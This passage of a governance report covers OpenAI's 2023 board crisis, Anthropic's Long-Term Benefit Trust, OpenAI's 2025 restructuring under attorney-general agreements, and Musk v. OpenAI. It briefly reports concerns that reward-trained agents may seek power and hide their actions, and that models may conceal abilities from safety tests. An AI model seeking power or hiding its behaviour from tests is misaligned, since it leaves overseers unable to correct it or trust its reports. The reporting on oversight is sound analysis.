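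Microsoft had no vote on the board, but it supplied the money and the computers. Altman had told an interviewer earlier in 2023 that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off access to its servers. A substantial part of Microsoft's investment was also thought to consist of cloud computing credits, which OpenAI could not use without that access. Microsoft's job offer then made it much easier for employees to leave. If they had left, they could have built similar models at Microsoft, where OpenAI's board had no authority, so even a director who cared only about safety had a reason to give in.

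Many employees also had a lot of money at stake. OpenAI paid them partly in equity, which they could seldom sell, and outside investors were preparing to buy some of it. After Altman's dismissal, investors began to pull out of these deals and considered valuing the equity at zero. After Altman returned, a sale to the investment firm Thrive Capital closed in February 2024, valuing OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier.

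*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, builds a general argument on these facts. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales had used "amoral drift" in 2017 to describe how market pressure makes listed companies drop their social commitments. Suppose a clean company's shares trade at $100, and a bidder who plans to pollute offers $110. One shareholder would pay $50 to prevent the pollution, but her votes have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of deciding the outcome. Refusing the offer is therefore worth five cents to her on average, while accepting it earns her $10, so she sells. Directors who expect such a bid may have the company pollute first, to raise profits and keep the bidder away.

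OpenAI's founders had removed that danger, since no bidder could buy control of the nonprofit. The Harvard chapter argues that they guarded against the wrong people, because the pressure came from "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who hold a large stake in future profits and whom the company cannot do without. An unhappy ordinary shareholder can sell without disrupting the company, but it may not survive if its engineers or the owner of its data centres leave. Equity also changes incentives, since an employee who lives on a salary has good reason to prefer a stable company, while one with a large block of shares may gain more from a risky plan that could multiply their value.

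The chapter states that its account of OpenAI is partly speculation, and it is weakest on the employees' motives. They may have wanted to protect their equity, but they may also have liked Altman, feared for their jobs or believed that OpenAI was good for the world. Sutskever said that he was not worried about his own equity that weekend, though his stake was worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He testified that he had changed sides because otherwise "the company would be destroyed", CTech reports. Saving the company would have served all of these motives, so the employees' threat to resign doesn't show which mattered most.

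A simpler explanation is that the board handled the dismissal badly. It gave no examples of Altman's dishonesty, even to people whose support it needed. Murati pressed the directors for a fuller justification while running the company for them. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he "never got clarity" about the reasons and called the directors' conduct "amateur city", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Sutskever had not expected the employees to feel strongly either way. A better-informed board would have known how they felt. The directors could have interviewed the witnesses named in the memo, found a successor who supported the decision, and had a documented case ready for the staff and Microsoft by Friday afternoon.

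Better communication would probably have helped, but there are two reasons to doubt it would have been enough. A longer inquiry would have given Altman more time to organise against it, as Sutskever feared. And Murati had supplied much of the evidence herself. She testified that Altman had at times deceived her and others, but she still wanted him to remain chief executive because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", a risk that more facts about Altman would not have removed.

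However, the risk depended on how many people were ready to leave. If the board's reasons had convinced a few hundred employees to stay, the company could have kept running and the threat would have been much weaker.

The board explained itself poorly and depended heavily on its staff and on Microsoft, and a single case can't settle how much each of these mattered. The case does show that a secure legal right to dismiss the chief executive does not guarantee that the dismissal will last. It is weaker evidence of how a board would fare in a dispute over one dangerous model, because employees who revolted over an unexplained dismissal might have accepted a delay to a release, especially if the board could point to a failed safety test. Staff also might not side with management at a company where the chief executive is less popular or no rival makes them a generous offer.

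Some critics would not regret the board's defeat. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) object to letting "self-appointed mission guardians" decide how much of the investors' profit to give up. According to the abstract on LexBlog, they argue that only Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, had tried this before, under Unilever's ownership, and that its guardians harmed investors and achieved the opposite of their mission. OpenAI's directors came close to a similar result, since holding out might have destroyed the organisation they were meant to guide and handed its staff to Microsoft. But this is also an argument for choosing and informing such directors better, and it does not show that investors would take more care with a dangerous model.

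The Harvard chapter considers how a company could weaken its employees' interest in profit. One option is to give staff more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if it has accidents. But whoever measured safety would have great influence over everyone's pay. Such share awards also usually pay out after about three years, while some harms may take much longer to appear. Another option is to pay staff in cash, using loans that the company need not repay if it meets its social goals. Few investors want to lend on those terms, though, and an AI developer needs billions of dollars.

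Roberto Tallarita, the law professor who in December 2023 first applied the idea of amoral drift to AI companies, doubts that company rules are enough to control catastrophic risks. The chapter quotes his view that good corporate governance can help "in the transitional phase", but that these risks call for the kind of extraordinary legal controls that governments use for nuclear proliferation and biological hazards.

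## Anthropic's trust as first designed, 2021 to 2025

Dario Amodei wrote most of the OpenAI Charter while he was OpenAI's vice president for research. In 2021 he and six other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. OpenAI had put a nonprofit in charge of a business, but they made Anthropic a for-profit company with ordinary shareholders. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, gradually gained the right to choose most of Anthropic's directors.

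When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers wanted to know whether the same could happen at Anthropic. Brian Israel, its general counsel, told them it could not, TIME reported in 2024. His answer reassured investors but also raised the question of how much the trust could do if it disagreed with management.

### A shareholder with no interest in profit

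Anthropic wrote an early version of the trust, called the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into the documents for its first large funding round in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, so the company used the time to redesign it with outside lawyers. Anthropic presented the result in September 2023, arguing that being a public benefit corporation was not enough because its directors still answered only to shareholders. It expected the trust to focus on extreme events and long-range risks and stay out of everyday business.

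Most trusts hold property for particular people, called beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustees misuse it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law, so it has no beneficiaries, and its trustees must pursue a stated purpose, which is the same as Anthropic's. Someone else must therefore be able to sue the trustees. According to Morley and colleagues, the trust agreement gives this right to the company and to groups of shareholders who have held enough of its shares for long enough, but does not mention the public.

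The trust's special shares, called Class T, let it elect and remove some of the directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its stock market listing, describes the shares as having no economic rights. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic either.

The Class T shares also entitle the trust to advance notice of certain major actions. From July 2024, for example, Anthropic had to give the trust five days' notice before a sale or transfer of shares carrying at least half of the votes. This is weaker than a veto, because the trustees would have to use those five days to persuade the directors to stop the deal, or to replace enough directors to stop it.

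The trust has five seats for voting trustees, who serve one-year terms. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search, and since then the trustees have elected their own successors. They must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about new trustees but do not need their approval.

Trustees can ask the company for any information reasonably suited to the trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse in order to protect customers' confidential information, or if a request would take clearly unreasonable effort. Under its safety framework (its published rules for which safeguards a model needs, given its measured capabilities), Anthropic also promised to send the trustees its test results promptly and a quarterly report on how well it was following the rules. Regular reports were a considerable improvement on the practice at OpenAI, where directors had learned of ChatGPT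 from social media, but the trustees still depended on Anthropic's staff to write them accurately.

### From one director to three

At first the trust could elect one of Anthropic's five directors. The number rose to two in July 2024 and three in November 2024. Anthropic said it started gradually so that it could correct mistakes in an untested structure, and because a young company often works best with few people involved in its decisions.

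The charter set the final step for 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. The date fell in November 2024, so the board must have made that determination around March 2024. Large investments, mostly from Amazon and Google, therefore gave the trust the right to a majority two and a half years early.

With three of the five board seats, the trust's appointees could in principle outvote the other directors. TIME concluded that they could probably not do anything as drastic as OpenAI's board had done, because they had the same duties to shareholders as the other directors and would face similar incentives. They did have the same duties, but it doesn't follow that they would face similar incentives, because a director whom the trust can remove has a reason to care about the trustees' opinion.

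The charter's voting rules may have been a more serious limit. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) points out that earlier versions required extra approval for certain decisions, either from the director elected by investors or from 61% of the board. Three of five directors make up only 60%, so the trust's three appointees would have needed a fourth vote. A confidential agreement with investors lists these decisions, so outsiders can't tell whether they included dismissing the chief executive.

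### How shareholders could change the trust

Anthropic said in 2023 that "sufficiently large supermajorities" of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, but it did not say how large they had to be. In May 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the website AI Lab Watch, objected to this in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. He argued that the trustees might lose their powers as soon as they did something shareholders disliked. Even if shareholders never used the override, the threat of it could keep the trustees from acting.

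Stein-Perlman then obtained Anthropic's charter from the state of Delaware and published the thresholds in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (2024). Shareholders could approve a change to the trust's rights in either of two ways. Both became harder in November 2025, a year after the final step of the phase-in.

| Route | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate votes by three groups | More than half of the founders' voting shares, more than half of the Series A shares and more than half of the other voting preferred shares | 75% of the founders' voting shares, 50% of the Series A shares and 75% of the other voting preferred shares |
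| One combined vote | 75% of all eligible votes | 85% of all eligible votes |

Investors in private companies usually buy preferred shares, and Anthropic's first large investors received Series A shares. Non-voting preferred shares and the trust's own Class T shares did not count under either route. According to Israel, Amazon and Google held no voting shares, so they could not take part. Holders of Series B shares could not take part either. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that later collapsed, had originally bought many of those shares.

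Suppose there are 100 eligible votes. The founders hold 40, the Series A investors 10, the other voting preferred shareholders 40, and employees and others 10. (The real division was not public.) In December 2025, some shareholders want to take away the trust's right to elect a third director.

- By separate votes, they need 30 of the founders' votes, 5 of the Series A votes and 30 of the other preferred votes. That makes 65, so the change passes even if the other 35 votes go against it.
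- By a combined vote, they need 85. Everyone except the founders has only 60 votes between them, so they need at least 25 from the founders.

In this example, the founders can block either route if they stay united, which protects the trust from outside investors as long as the founders support it. The trust has much less protection if the founders want to weaken it, because they need only some of the investors to agree.

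The earlier rules were looser. In December 2024, the separate votes would have required 21, 6 and 21 votes, a total of 48 out of 100, so a minority of the votes could have satisfied the shareholder part of the test. Stein-Perlman called Anthropic's talk of large supermajorities "odd and misleading" if it referred to this rule, though he thought it might refer to the trust agreement instead.

A change to these parts of the charter also needed the support of at least 75% of the board, or four of its five directors. Once the trust had elected three of them, at least two of its own appointees would have had to agree, so the 65 votes in the example would not be enough by themselves. The trustees could also replace an appointee who they feared would vote for the change.

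### What the charter did not settle

Stein-Perlman found no major problems in the charter, but he said he was not an expert in corporate law and might have missed a loophole. The charter also didn't include the trust agreement's terms or show who owned the voting shares, and he needed both to judge the trust.

The trust agreement governs the trustees themselves. Morley and colleagues describe three ways to make major changes to the arrangement: with the consent of the trustees and shareholders, with the consent of the trustees and directors (only until the trust could elect a majority of the board), or by a supermajority of shareholders alone. They say the trust agreement, the charter and the other main contracts all use these procedures. But outsiders could not check whether changing the trust agreement also required 75% of the board. If it did not, shareholders could perhaps have rewritten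 the rules for choosing trustees without changing the Class T shares.

This question was still open in October 2026, after Anthropic had amended its charter before the listing. On loops's reading, the amended charter gave shareholders no way to override the trust, and even converting the Class T shares into ordinary ones needed the trust's consent. Any override therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was still not public.

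Stein-Perlman argued that Anthropic could easily have published the thresholds, which were only a few percentages, so it had probably withheld them because they looked bad. He later tentatively concluded that they were "super reasonable", though he could not fully work out who held the shares. He had also worried that shareholders could use their right to enforce the trust to control it. Someone independent told him that this right was normal in Delaware and mattered only if the trustees broke the rules, but he had not verified this.

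His claim that the trust might be powerless therefore looks too strong, at least for the period after November 2025. But his request for the trust agreement was reasonable. He did not insist that the trust have as much power as possible, and he suggested that Anthropic could let an auditor read the agreement and publish an opinion on it.

### The case for an override

Anthropic called the trust an experiment and the shareholders' override a "failsafe". Noah Feldman, a Harvard law professor who advised on the trust, knew of no earlier attempt at quite the same structure. The trustees choose their own successors and answer to no voters. If they neglected their work or kept electing incompetent directors, the company might have no way to replace them without an override. Anthropic wanted the trust to be hard to undo but thought such structures were rarely "right on the first try". It planned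 to raise the thresholds for an override as it gained experience and its models became more powerful.

This is a good argument for having some kind of override, but a weaker one for giving it to shareholders, because the trust exists partly to restrain them. Anthropic could have required a court or another independent body to agree that the trust had failed, but investors might have found that harder to accept, and Anthropic needed billions of dollars from them. Giving the founders and the first investors separate votes was a compromise. They were more likely than later shareholders to care about the mission, although founders could still change their minds and early investors could sell their shares.

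### Trustees, directors and empty seats

The trust's first chair was Neil Buddy Shah, who ran the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees were Kanika Bahl, head of the development charity Evidence Action; Zach Robinson, interim head of Effective Ventures US, a charity linked to the effective altruism movement; Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute; and Paul Christiano, who had founded the Alignment Research Center to study how to keep advanced AI under human control.

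Matheny left in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work. Christiano left in April 2024 for a job at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Stein-Perlman regarded them as the trust's two experts on AI safety. Nobody replaced either of them for 14 months after Christiano left.

In June 2025 the trustees elected Richard Fontaine, head of the think tank Center for a New American Security. He had worked at the National Security Council and the State Department, and Anthropic emphasised his foreign policy and security experience. Wiggers (2025) reported in *Anthropic appoints a national security expert to its governing trust* that the appointment came a day after the company announced new models for US national security work. One seat remained empty for the rest of the year. Anthropic (2026) announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme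 Court judge, joined the trustees in January 2026 as Bahl and Robinson left.

The trust was also slow to elect directors. It had planned to choose its first in September 2023, but Anthropic did not announce one until May 2024, in *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors*. Kreps, who ran the data company Confluent, joined Dario Amodei, Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei (Dario's sister), and Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, left at the same time, so the board had four members instead of the expected five.

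In May 2025 the trust appointed its second director, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, as Advanced Television's *Netflix’s Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025) reported. By then the trust had been entitled to a second director for ten months and to a third for six. Stein-Perlman believes that Daniela Amodei held the third seat and that the trustees left her in it. Anthropic did not announce until April 2026 that directors appointed by the trust made up a majority of the board.

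The right to elect a director did not oblige the trust to do so by a set date, and a careful search can take months. But the delay may have weakened the trust's defences. From May 2024 to May 2025, Kreps was the only one of the four directors newly appointed by the trust. If the 75% rule counted only sitting directors, the other three could have approved a change to the trust without him. The trustees could have prevented this by filling their seats before the change was approved.

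The new trustees' expertise was relevant to some of the main dangers. Someone who has worked on national security may understand better than an AI researcher what a hostile government could do with a model that is good at hacking, but is less likely to know whether a safety test would catch a model that hides its abilities. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), considered the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Trustees do not have to judge models themselves if they elect directors who can, but Kreps and Hastings had both made their careers building technology companies.

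## OpenAI's conversion and the attorneys general, 2024 to 2026

### The plan to separate the business

In December 2024, a month after Anthropic's trust gained the right to elect a majority of Anthropic's board, OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the business. A new public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", and the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. The nonprofit would still own shares, but with no more power than any other minority shareholder. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a coalition that opposed the plan, cites reports that the stake would be worth about $30 billion. That was between 9% and 19% of the company, depending on the valuation used.

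OpenAI could not easily carry out its conversion over the objections of two state attorneys general, because its business belonged to a charity incorporated in Delaware with assets in California. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, and OpenAI's mission names all of humanity as the beneficiary. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review on 9 October 2024 after reading news of the plan. She hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, and worked with Rob Bonta, California's attorney general.

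Former employees and nonprofit groups urged both attorneys general to intervene. Not For Private Gain, whose organisers include a former OpenAI employee, sent them an open letter in April 2025. Musk was already suing OpenAI and had bid for the nonprofit's assets.

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI changed course and announced that the nonprofit would keep control. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. A press release from Jennings's own office is bound to put her role in a good light, but she and Bonta were the only opponents with the authority to sue the charity's directors on the public's behalf. OpenAI gave way on control but still planned to remove the caps on investors' profits and give everyone with a stake ordinary shares. It later promised that the nonprofit's stake would exceed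 $100 billion.

Bonta's office and OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding on 27 October 2025. Jennings issued a statement of no objection the next day, with largely the same conditions, and OpenAI completed the restructuring.

### Who owns the company and who picks its directors

The nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held a 26% stake, worth about $130 billion, when the deal closed. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

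The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, called Class N, which carry the sole right to appoint its directors. The Foundation would still appoint every director if new investors diluted its 26% stake to 1%. Microsoft owns slightly more of the company than the Foundation does but can't appoint any directors.

The Foundation can remove a director at any time. According to *Not For Private Gain*, the company's charter also lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, which is two directors on a board of seven.

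Removing directors against the Foundation's wishes would be hard. If every share carries one vote, the other shareholders have 74% of the votes and need 66.7%, so the holders of nine-tenths of those shares would have to agree. Without Microsoft, they would have only 47%. Shareholders could still use the threat of removal to discourage a director from being too cautious, but the Foundation would choose any replacement.

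The Foundation also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The company was worth about $500 billion at the time, so it would have to be worth more than $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same. The Foundation gets more shares the further the price is above the target.

This gives the Foundation a financial reason to prefer risky plans. Suppose a cautious plan would certainly raise the share price ninefold, while a hurried one has an even chance of raising it fifteenfold or threefold. Both plans raise the value of ordinary shares ninefold on average, but the warrant pays nothing under the cautious plan and pays half the time under the hurried one. OpenAI's old cap on returns was meant to weaken this kind of incentive among investors. Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant could bias decisions about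 releasing models.

### Mission before profit

Of the 28 clauses in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), clause 8 changes the directors' duties the most. It requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on "safety and security issues". OpenAI had to write this rule into the company's charter.

Suppose tests show that a new model is unusually good at hacking, and a three-month delay to add safeguards would cost $2 billion in sales. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation would have to weigh that loss against the public's safety, but OpenAI's directors must ignore it. They must also ignore the Foundation's financial interest, including the warrant, because the Foundation is a shareholder.

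The rule does not require directors to be cautious. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and a director could sincerely argue that an early release serves it by helping people who defend computer systems or by keeping a less careful rival from taking the lead. A court would find it hard to tell whether the director's real motive was commercial. Clause 8 also does not define safety and security issues, except to include everything the Safety and Security Committee decides. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not clearly covering other choices where profit and mission may conflict, such as lobbying.

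### The power to halt a release

The Safety and Security Committee is part of the Foundation's board, not the company's. Under clause 11 of the California Attorney General's memorandum, it can require the company to take steps to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own safety framework would permit the release. This matters because a framework only covers dangers that its authors thought of and that the company's tests can measure.

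Under Clause 9, a contract between the company and the Foundation gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI must send this contract to the attorney general but does not have to publish it. The clause also refers to a board document of 15 September 2024 that sets out the committee's authority. OpenAI had not published this document when Not For Private Gain asked for it.

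Outsiders therefore can't tell how the approval right works in practice. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes OpenAI's internal procedure. A group of staff assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or someone he designates then decides whether it is safe enough to release. The committee can intervene. A busy or uninformed committee would delay a release if management must wait for its approval, but would let the release through if the committee has to object to stop it.

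The committee's chair must sit on the Foundation's board but not the company's. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who already led the committee, kept the post. He may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives everything the company's directors receive, plus any further safety information shared with them. But he still depends on management to give the board that information.

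Clause 13 requires the company to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, research and access to models that it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The committee could in principle use this clause to ask for engineers to run its own tests. Not For Private Gain argues that the committee needs full-time staff and consultants, because part-time directors cannot oversee thousands of employees by themselves.

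### Vetoes and notice

A buyer of 51% of the ordinary shares, like the one in the example at the start, could not take over OpenAI by replacing the board. Clause 7 of the California Attorney General's memorandum blocks several other routes. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to:

- sell itself or its material assets;
- change the part of its charter that contains the mission;
- create new shares that vote on directors, with some exceptions;
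- issue more Class N shares, or weaken the rights that come with them.

The Foundation's board can still give this protection away, because clause 2 lets the board alone decide whether to give up the Class N shares. Clause 19 requires it to give the attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a loss of its right to appoint directors or a move of either headquarters out of California.

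The attorney general can't veto any of these under the memorandum, but can use the 21 days to negotiate or to seek a court order. An incomplete notice does not count as filed, so the Foundation can't use up the 21 days by sending a vague one. The attorney general may also hire experts to examine the deal, and the Foundation must pay their reasonable costs. Three weeks is a short time to analyse a sale worth hundreds of billions of dollars, though it is much better than learning about the sale afterwards.

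Releasing a new model does not trigger this notice. The attorney general must receive advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, but the memorandum does not say how many days in advance. Otherwise the office relies on regular meetings. Members of a Foundation board committee must be available twice a year, and senior company staff every quarter. A model could produce its first worrying test result and be released to the public between two meetings.

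### How long it lasts and what happens after a breach

The memorandum has no expiry date, and clause 27 allows termination only if both sides agree in writing. A future attorney general could therefore release OpenAI from its promises, but OpenAI can't end the agreement on its own. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

The California Attorney General's memorandum includes no fines or other penalties. If OpenAI broke a promise, the attorney general would have to sue and ask the judge for a remedy, such as an order to restore the committee's powers. A lawsuit works reasonably well for a breach that a court can reverse, but badly if the company releases a dangerous model without letting the committee review it, especially if it publishes the weights.

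The state's agreement not to object also depended on OpenAI having given it accurate and complete information, so Bonta or a successor could reopen the matter if OpenAI had misled the office. But by then investors would have bought and sold shares in the new company, and few judges would want to undo that. The threat of an ordinary charity lawsuit is probably more useful. The attorney general reserved all existing rights, and Jennings told the Financial Times that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom".

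### Nearly the same people on both boards

In June 2026 the Foundation had eight directors. Bret Taylor was chair, and the others were Altman, Kolter, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the investor Adebayo Ogunlesi. All except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so seven of the eight people supervising the company were its own directors.

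This is why critics call the Foundation's control illusory. If the company's directors approved a profitable plan that harmed the mission, the Foundation should replace them, but the Foundation directors voting on this would be the same seven people. Not For Private Gain argues that if they are loyal mainly to the company, the power to hire and fire is "effectively meaningless". It would then mainly protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The coalition cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering such powers to fend off a takeover by Musk.

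The overlap between the boards can matter even if the directors are honest. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many people on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." OpenAI describes all of the Foundation's directors except Altman as independent, but under clause 15 the company's board judges which of its own members are independent. Not For Private Gain argues that some of them have outside business ties to OpenAI that could bias them.

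OpenAI says the overlap is meant to avoid "fragmented governance" and keep the mission and commercial success moving together. This reasoning has some merit, because the directors who run the company know what it is building, while a separate board might learn as little as the old one did about ChatGPT. OpenAI also had only one board before 2025, so the restructuring did not remove an existing check between two boards.

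But the old board owed its duty to the nonprofit's mission alone. The same people now also owe a duty to a company with shareholders, and they have to keep track of which duty applies. The conflict is limited on safety and security, where clause 8 requires them to consider only the mission, whichever board they are acting on. On other matters the conflict is real, and clause 21 provides only for annual training on the difference between the duties. The Foundation's control is therefore a strong protection against a hostile buyer, but a much weaker one against the company's own directors.

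The attorneys general required a little more separation. By late October 2026 the Foundation needed a second director who did not sit on the company's board, but the two states worded this differently. The Delaware Department of Justice asked for at least two such directors, including Kolter, so a new director could be the second. California's clause 14 requires "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides the committee's chair. If "current" means someone who was on the Foundation's board in October 2025, one of the seven would have had to leave the company's board.

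Two outsiders would still be a small minority, and the memorandum requires only the chair of the Safety and Security Committee to come from outside the company's board. People who owe duties to the company's shareholders can therefore hold most of the votes on halting a release.

### The coalition's verdict

Not For Private Gain called the outcome "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission" but also a substantial improvement on the original plan. Its own comparison shows that the two judgements use different baselines.

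| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| What does the nonprofit control? | The management of the business | Nothing beyond a minority shareholder's votes | The choice of directors, and approval of safety and security decisions |
| Can attorneys general oversee the business? | Yes, through the nonprofit | Hardly at all | Yes, through the nonprofit's remaining powers and the new agreements |
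| Does the nonprofit govern AGI? | Yes | No | No special right |
| What is its financial interest? | About 2% of the shares and all profits above the caps | About 9% to 19% | 26% and a warrant |

The charity got a larger stake but gave up its right to every dollar above the caps. If OpenAI became as valuable as its founders hoped, those dollars could have been worth far more than a 26% stake. OpenAI did not disclose the full terms of the caps or the warrant, so outsiders cannot calculate whether the charity came out ahead.

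The nonprofit's loss of control over AGI is clearer. OpenAI had reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern, and Microsoft's licence did not cover it, so the nonprofit could have kept such a system off the market. The new deal gives Microsoft access to OpenAI's models through 2032, including any with human-level intelligence, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains. The committee could still halt a release for safety reasons, but the nonprofit cannot veto the sale of AGI on the grounds that it would be bad for humanity in some other way.

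Clause 4 also requires the company to publish the OpenAI Charter as the principles it will use to carry out its mission. A lawyer in Delaware's office called this "one of the key concessions that we got". The coalition interpreted it as a renewed promise to stop competing with a safer project that is close to AGI. Altman left that promise out of his own list of principles six months later. The promise was not in the certificate of incorporation, and the coalition acknowledged that it would have to be there to bind the company legally.

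The coalition listed five things to watch over the following year. It wanted directors to manage their two loyalties openly, the Foundation to appoint an independent chief executive and a new director with relevant expertise, the safety committee to get proper resources, and OpenAI to publish more. The Foundation took a clear step toward one of these in September 2026.

### Paul Christiano joins the Foundation's board

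The OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. This satisfies Delaware's condition, but perhaps not California's.

Christiano (2026) gives his reasons in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, and describes these figures as subjective beliefs, not the output of a model. He does not think AI companies, including OpenAI, are on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

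Christiano's argument starts from AI that can do AI research. OpenAI has predicted that it might be able to fully automate this research within 18 months, while his guess ranges from several months to several years. Automated researchers could then improve the systems they run on. He thinks this loop might produce more progress in algorithms within six months than human researchers have made in nearly a decade. Developers also train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which could teach the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. Recent incidents convinced him that this worry is more than theoretical.

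Christiano believes that reducing risk to an acceptable level would require coordination within and between countries. He joined because a single developer can still do a lot by strengthening its safeguards, slowing down if necessary, sharing evidence about risks and working towards common standards. This is a reasonable argument for taking the seat even if he expects to lose some arguments, since the committee already has the legal power to halt a release but might lack the expertise to know when to use it.

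However, a respected safety researcher may make a board look more independent than it is, and Christiano has only one vote on the committee. He partly anticipated this concern, writing that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". That standard is hard to apply while the documents defining the committee's powers are secret. Christiano also still advises the US government's centre for testing AI models, but he now recuses himself from all model evaluations and all matters involving OpenAI, so the government loses some of his expertise.

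### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk asked a federal court to undo the conversion. He had sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust by turning the nonprofit he funded into a commercial business, and had unjustly enriched themselves. He accused Microsoft of helping them.

Musk changed the remedies he sought shortly before the trial. In January 2026 he had asked for more than $100 billion, which the nonprofit would have paid to him, according to a court filing by OpenAI (2026). He now asked for the money to go to charity. He also wanted the court to remove Altman from the board and unwind the for-profit company. OpenAI called the new demands "legally improper". But they fit his claim better, because it is awkward for a donor to accuse others of looting a charity while asking for its money himself.

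The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and sold the Picassos. OpenAI replied that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever. It also said that Musk had wanted control for himself and sued only after founding a competitor, xAI.

The nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that this was the first question on the verdict form and that they stopped there. Musk had three years to bring the trust claim and filed in August 2024, so he was too late if the time limit had started running before August 2021. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations ended in 2017 and that it set up the for-profit company in 2019. Musk argued that the breach was not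 complete, or at least not visible to him, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, which he said had ended the caps on profits.

The jury's verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it on 18 May 2026 and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. She had twice refused to dismiss the case because the timing was a disputed question of fact.

OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called the result "a substantive one", and it was in the sense that Musk got nothing he asked for. But the court did not decide whether the founders' emails and Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, whether Altman and Brockman had broken it, or whether a charity may become the minority owner of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Molo stressed that there was "no finding on breach of charitable trust".

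The attorneys general also left those questions open. Their agreement not to object to one transaction, on certain conditions, is not a court ruling that it was lawful. Clause 23 of the California memorandum leaves other litigation unaffected, and a state could still sue over the Foundation's later conduct.

Musk announced on the day of the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Goldman (2026) reports in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the judge suggested he would struggle, because appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact and there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for this finding. Even if he won the appeal, the next step would probably be another trial.

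### Plans to sell shares to the public

The verdict removed an obstacle to a stock market listing. By then investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Three weeks later OpenAI filed confidentially with the US securities regulator to list its shares, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff to expect a listing in 2027 or sooner, according to Dina's *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (2026).

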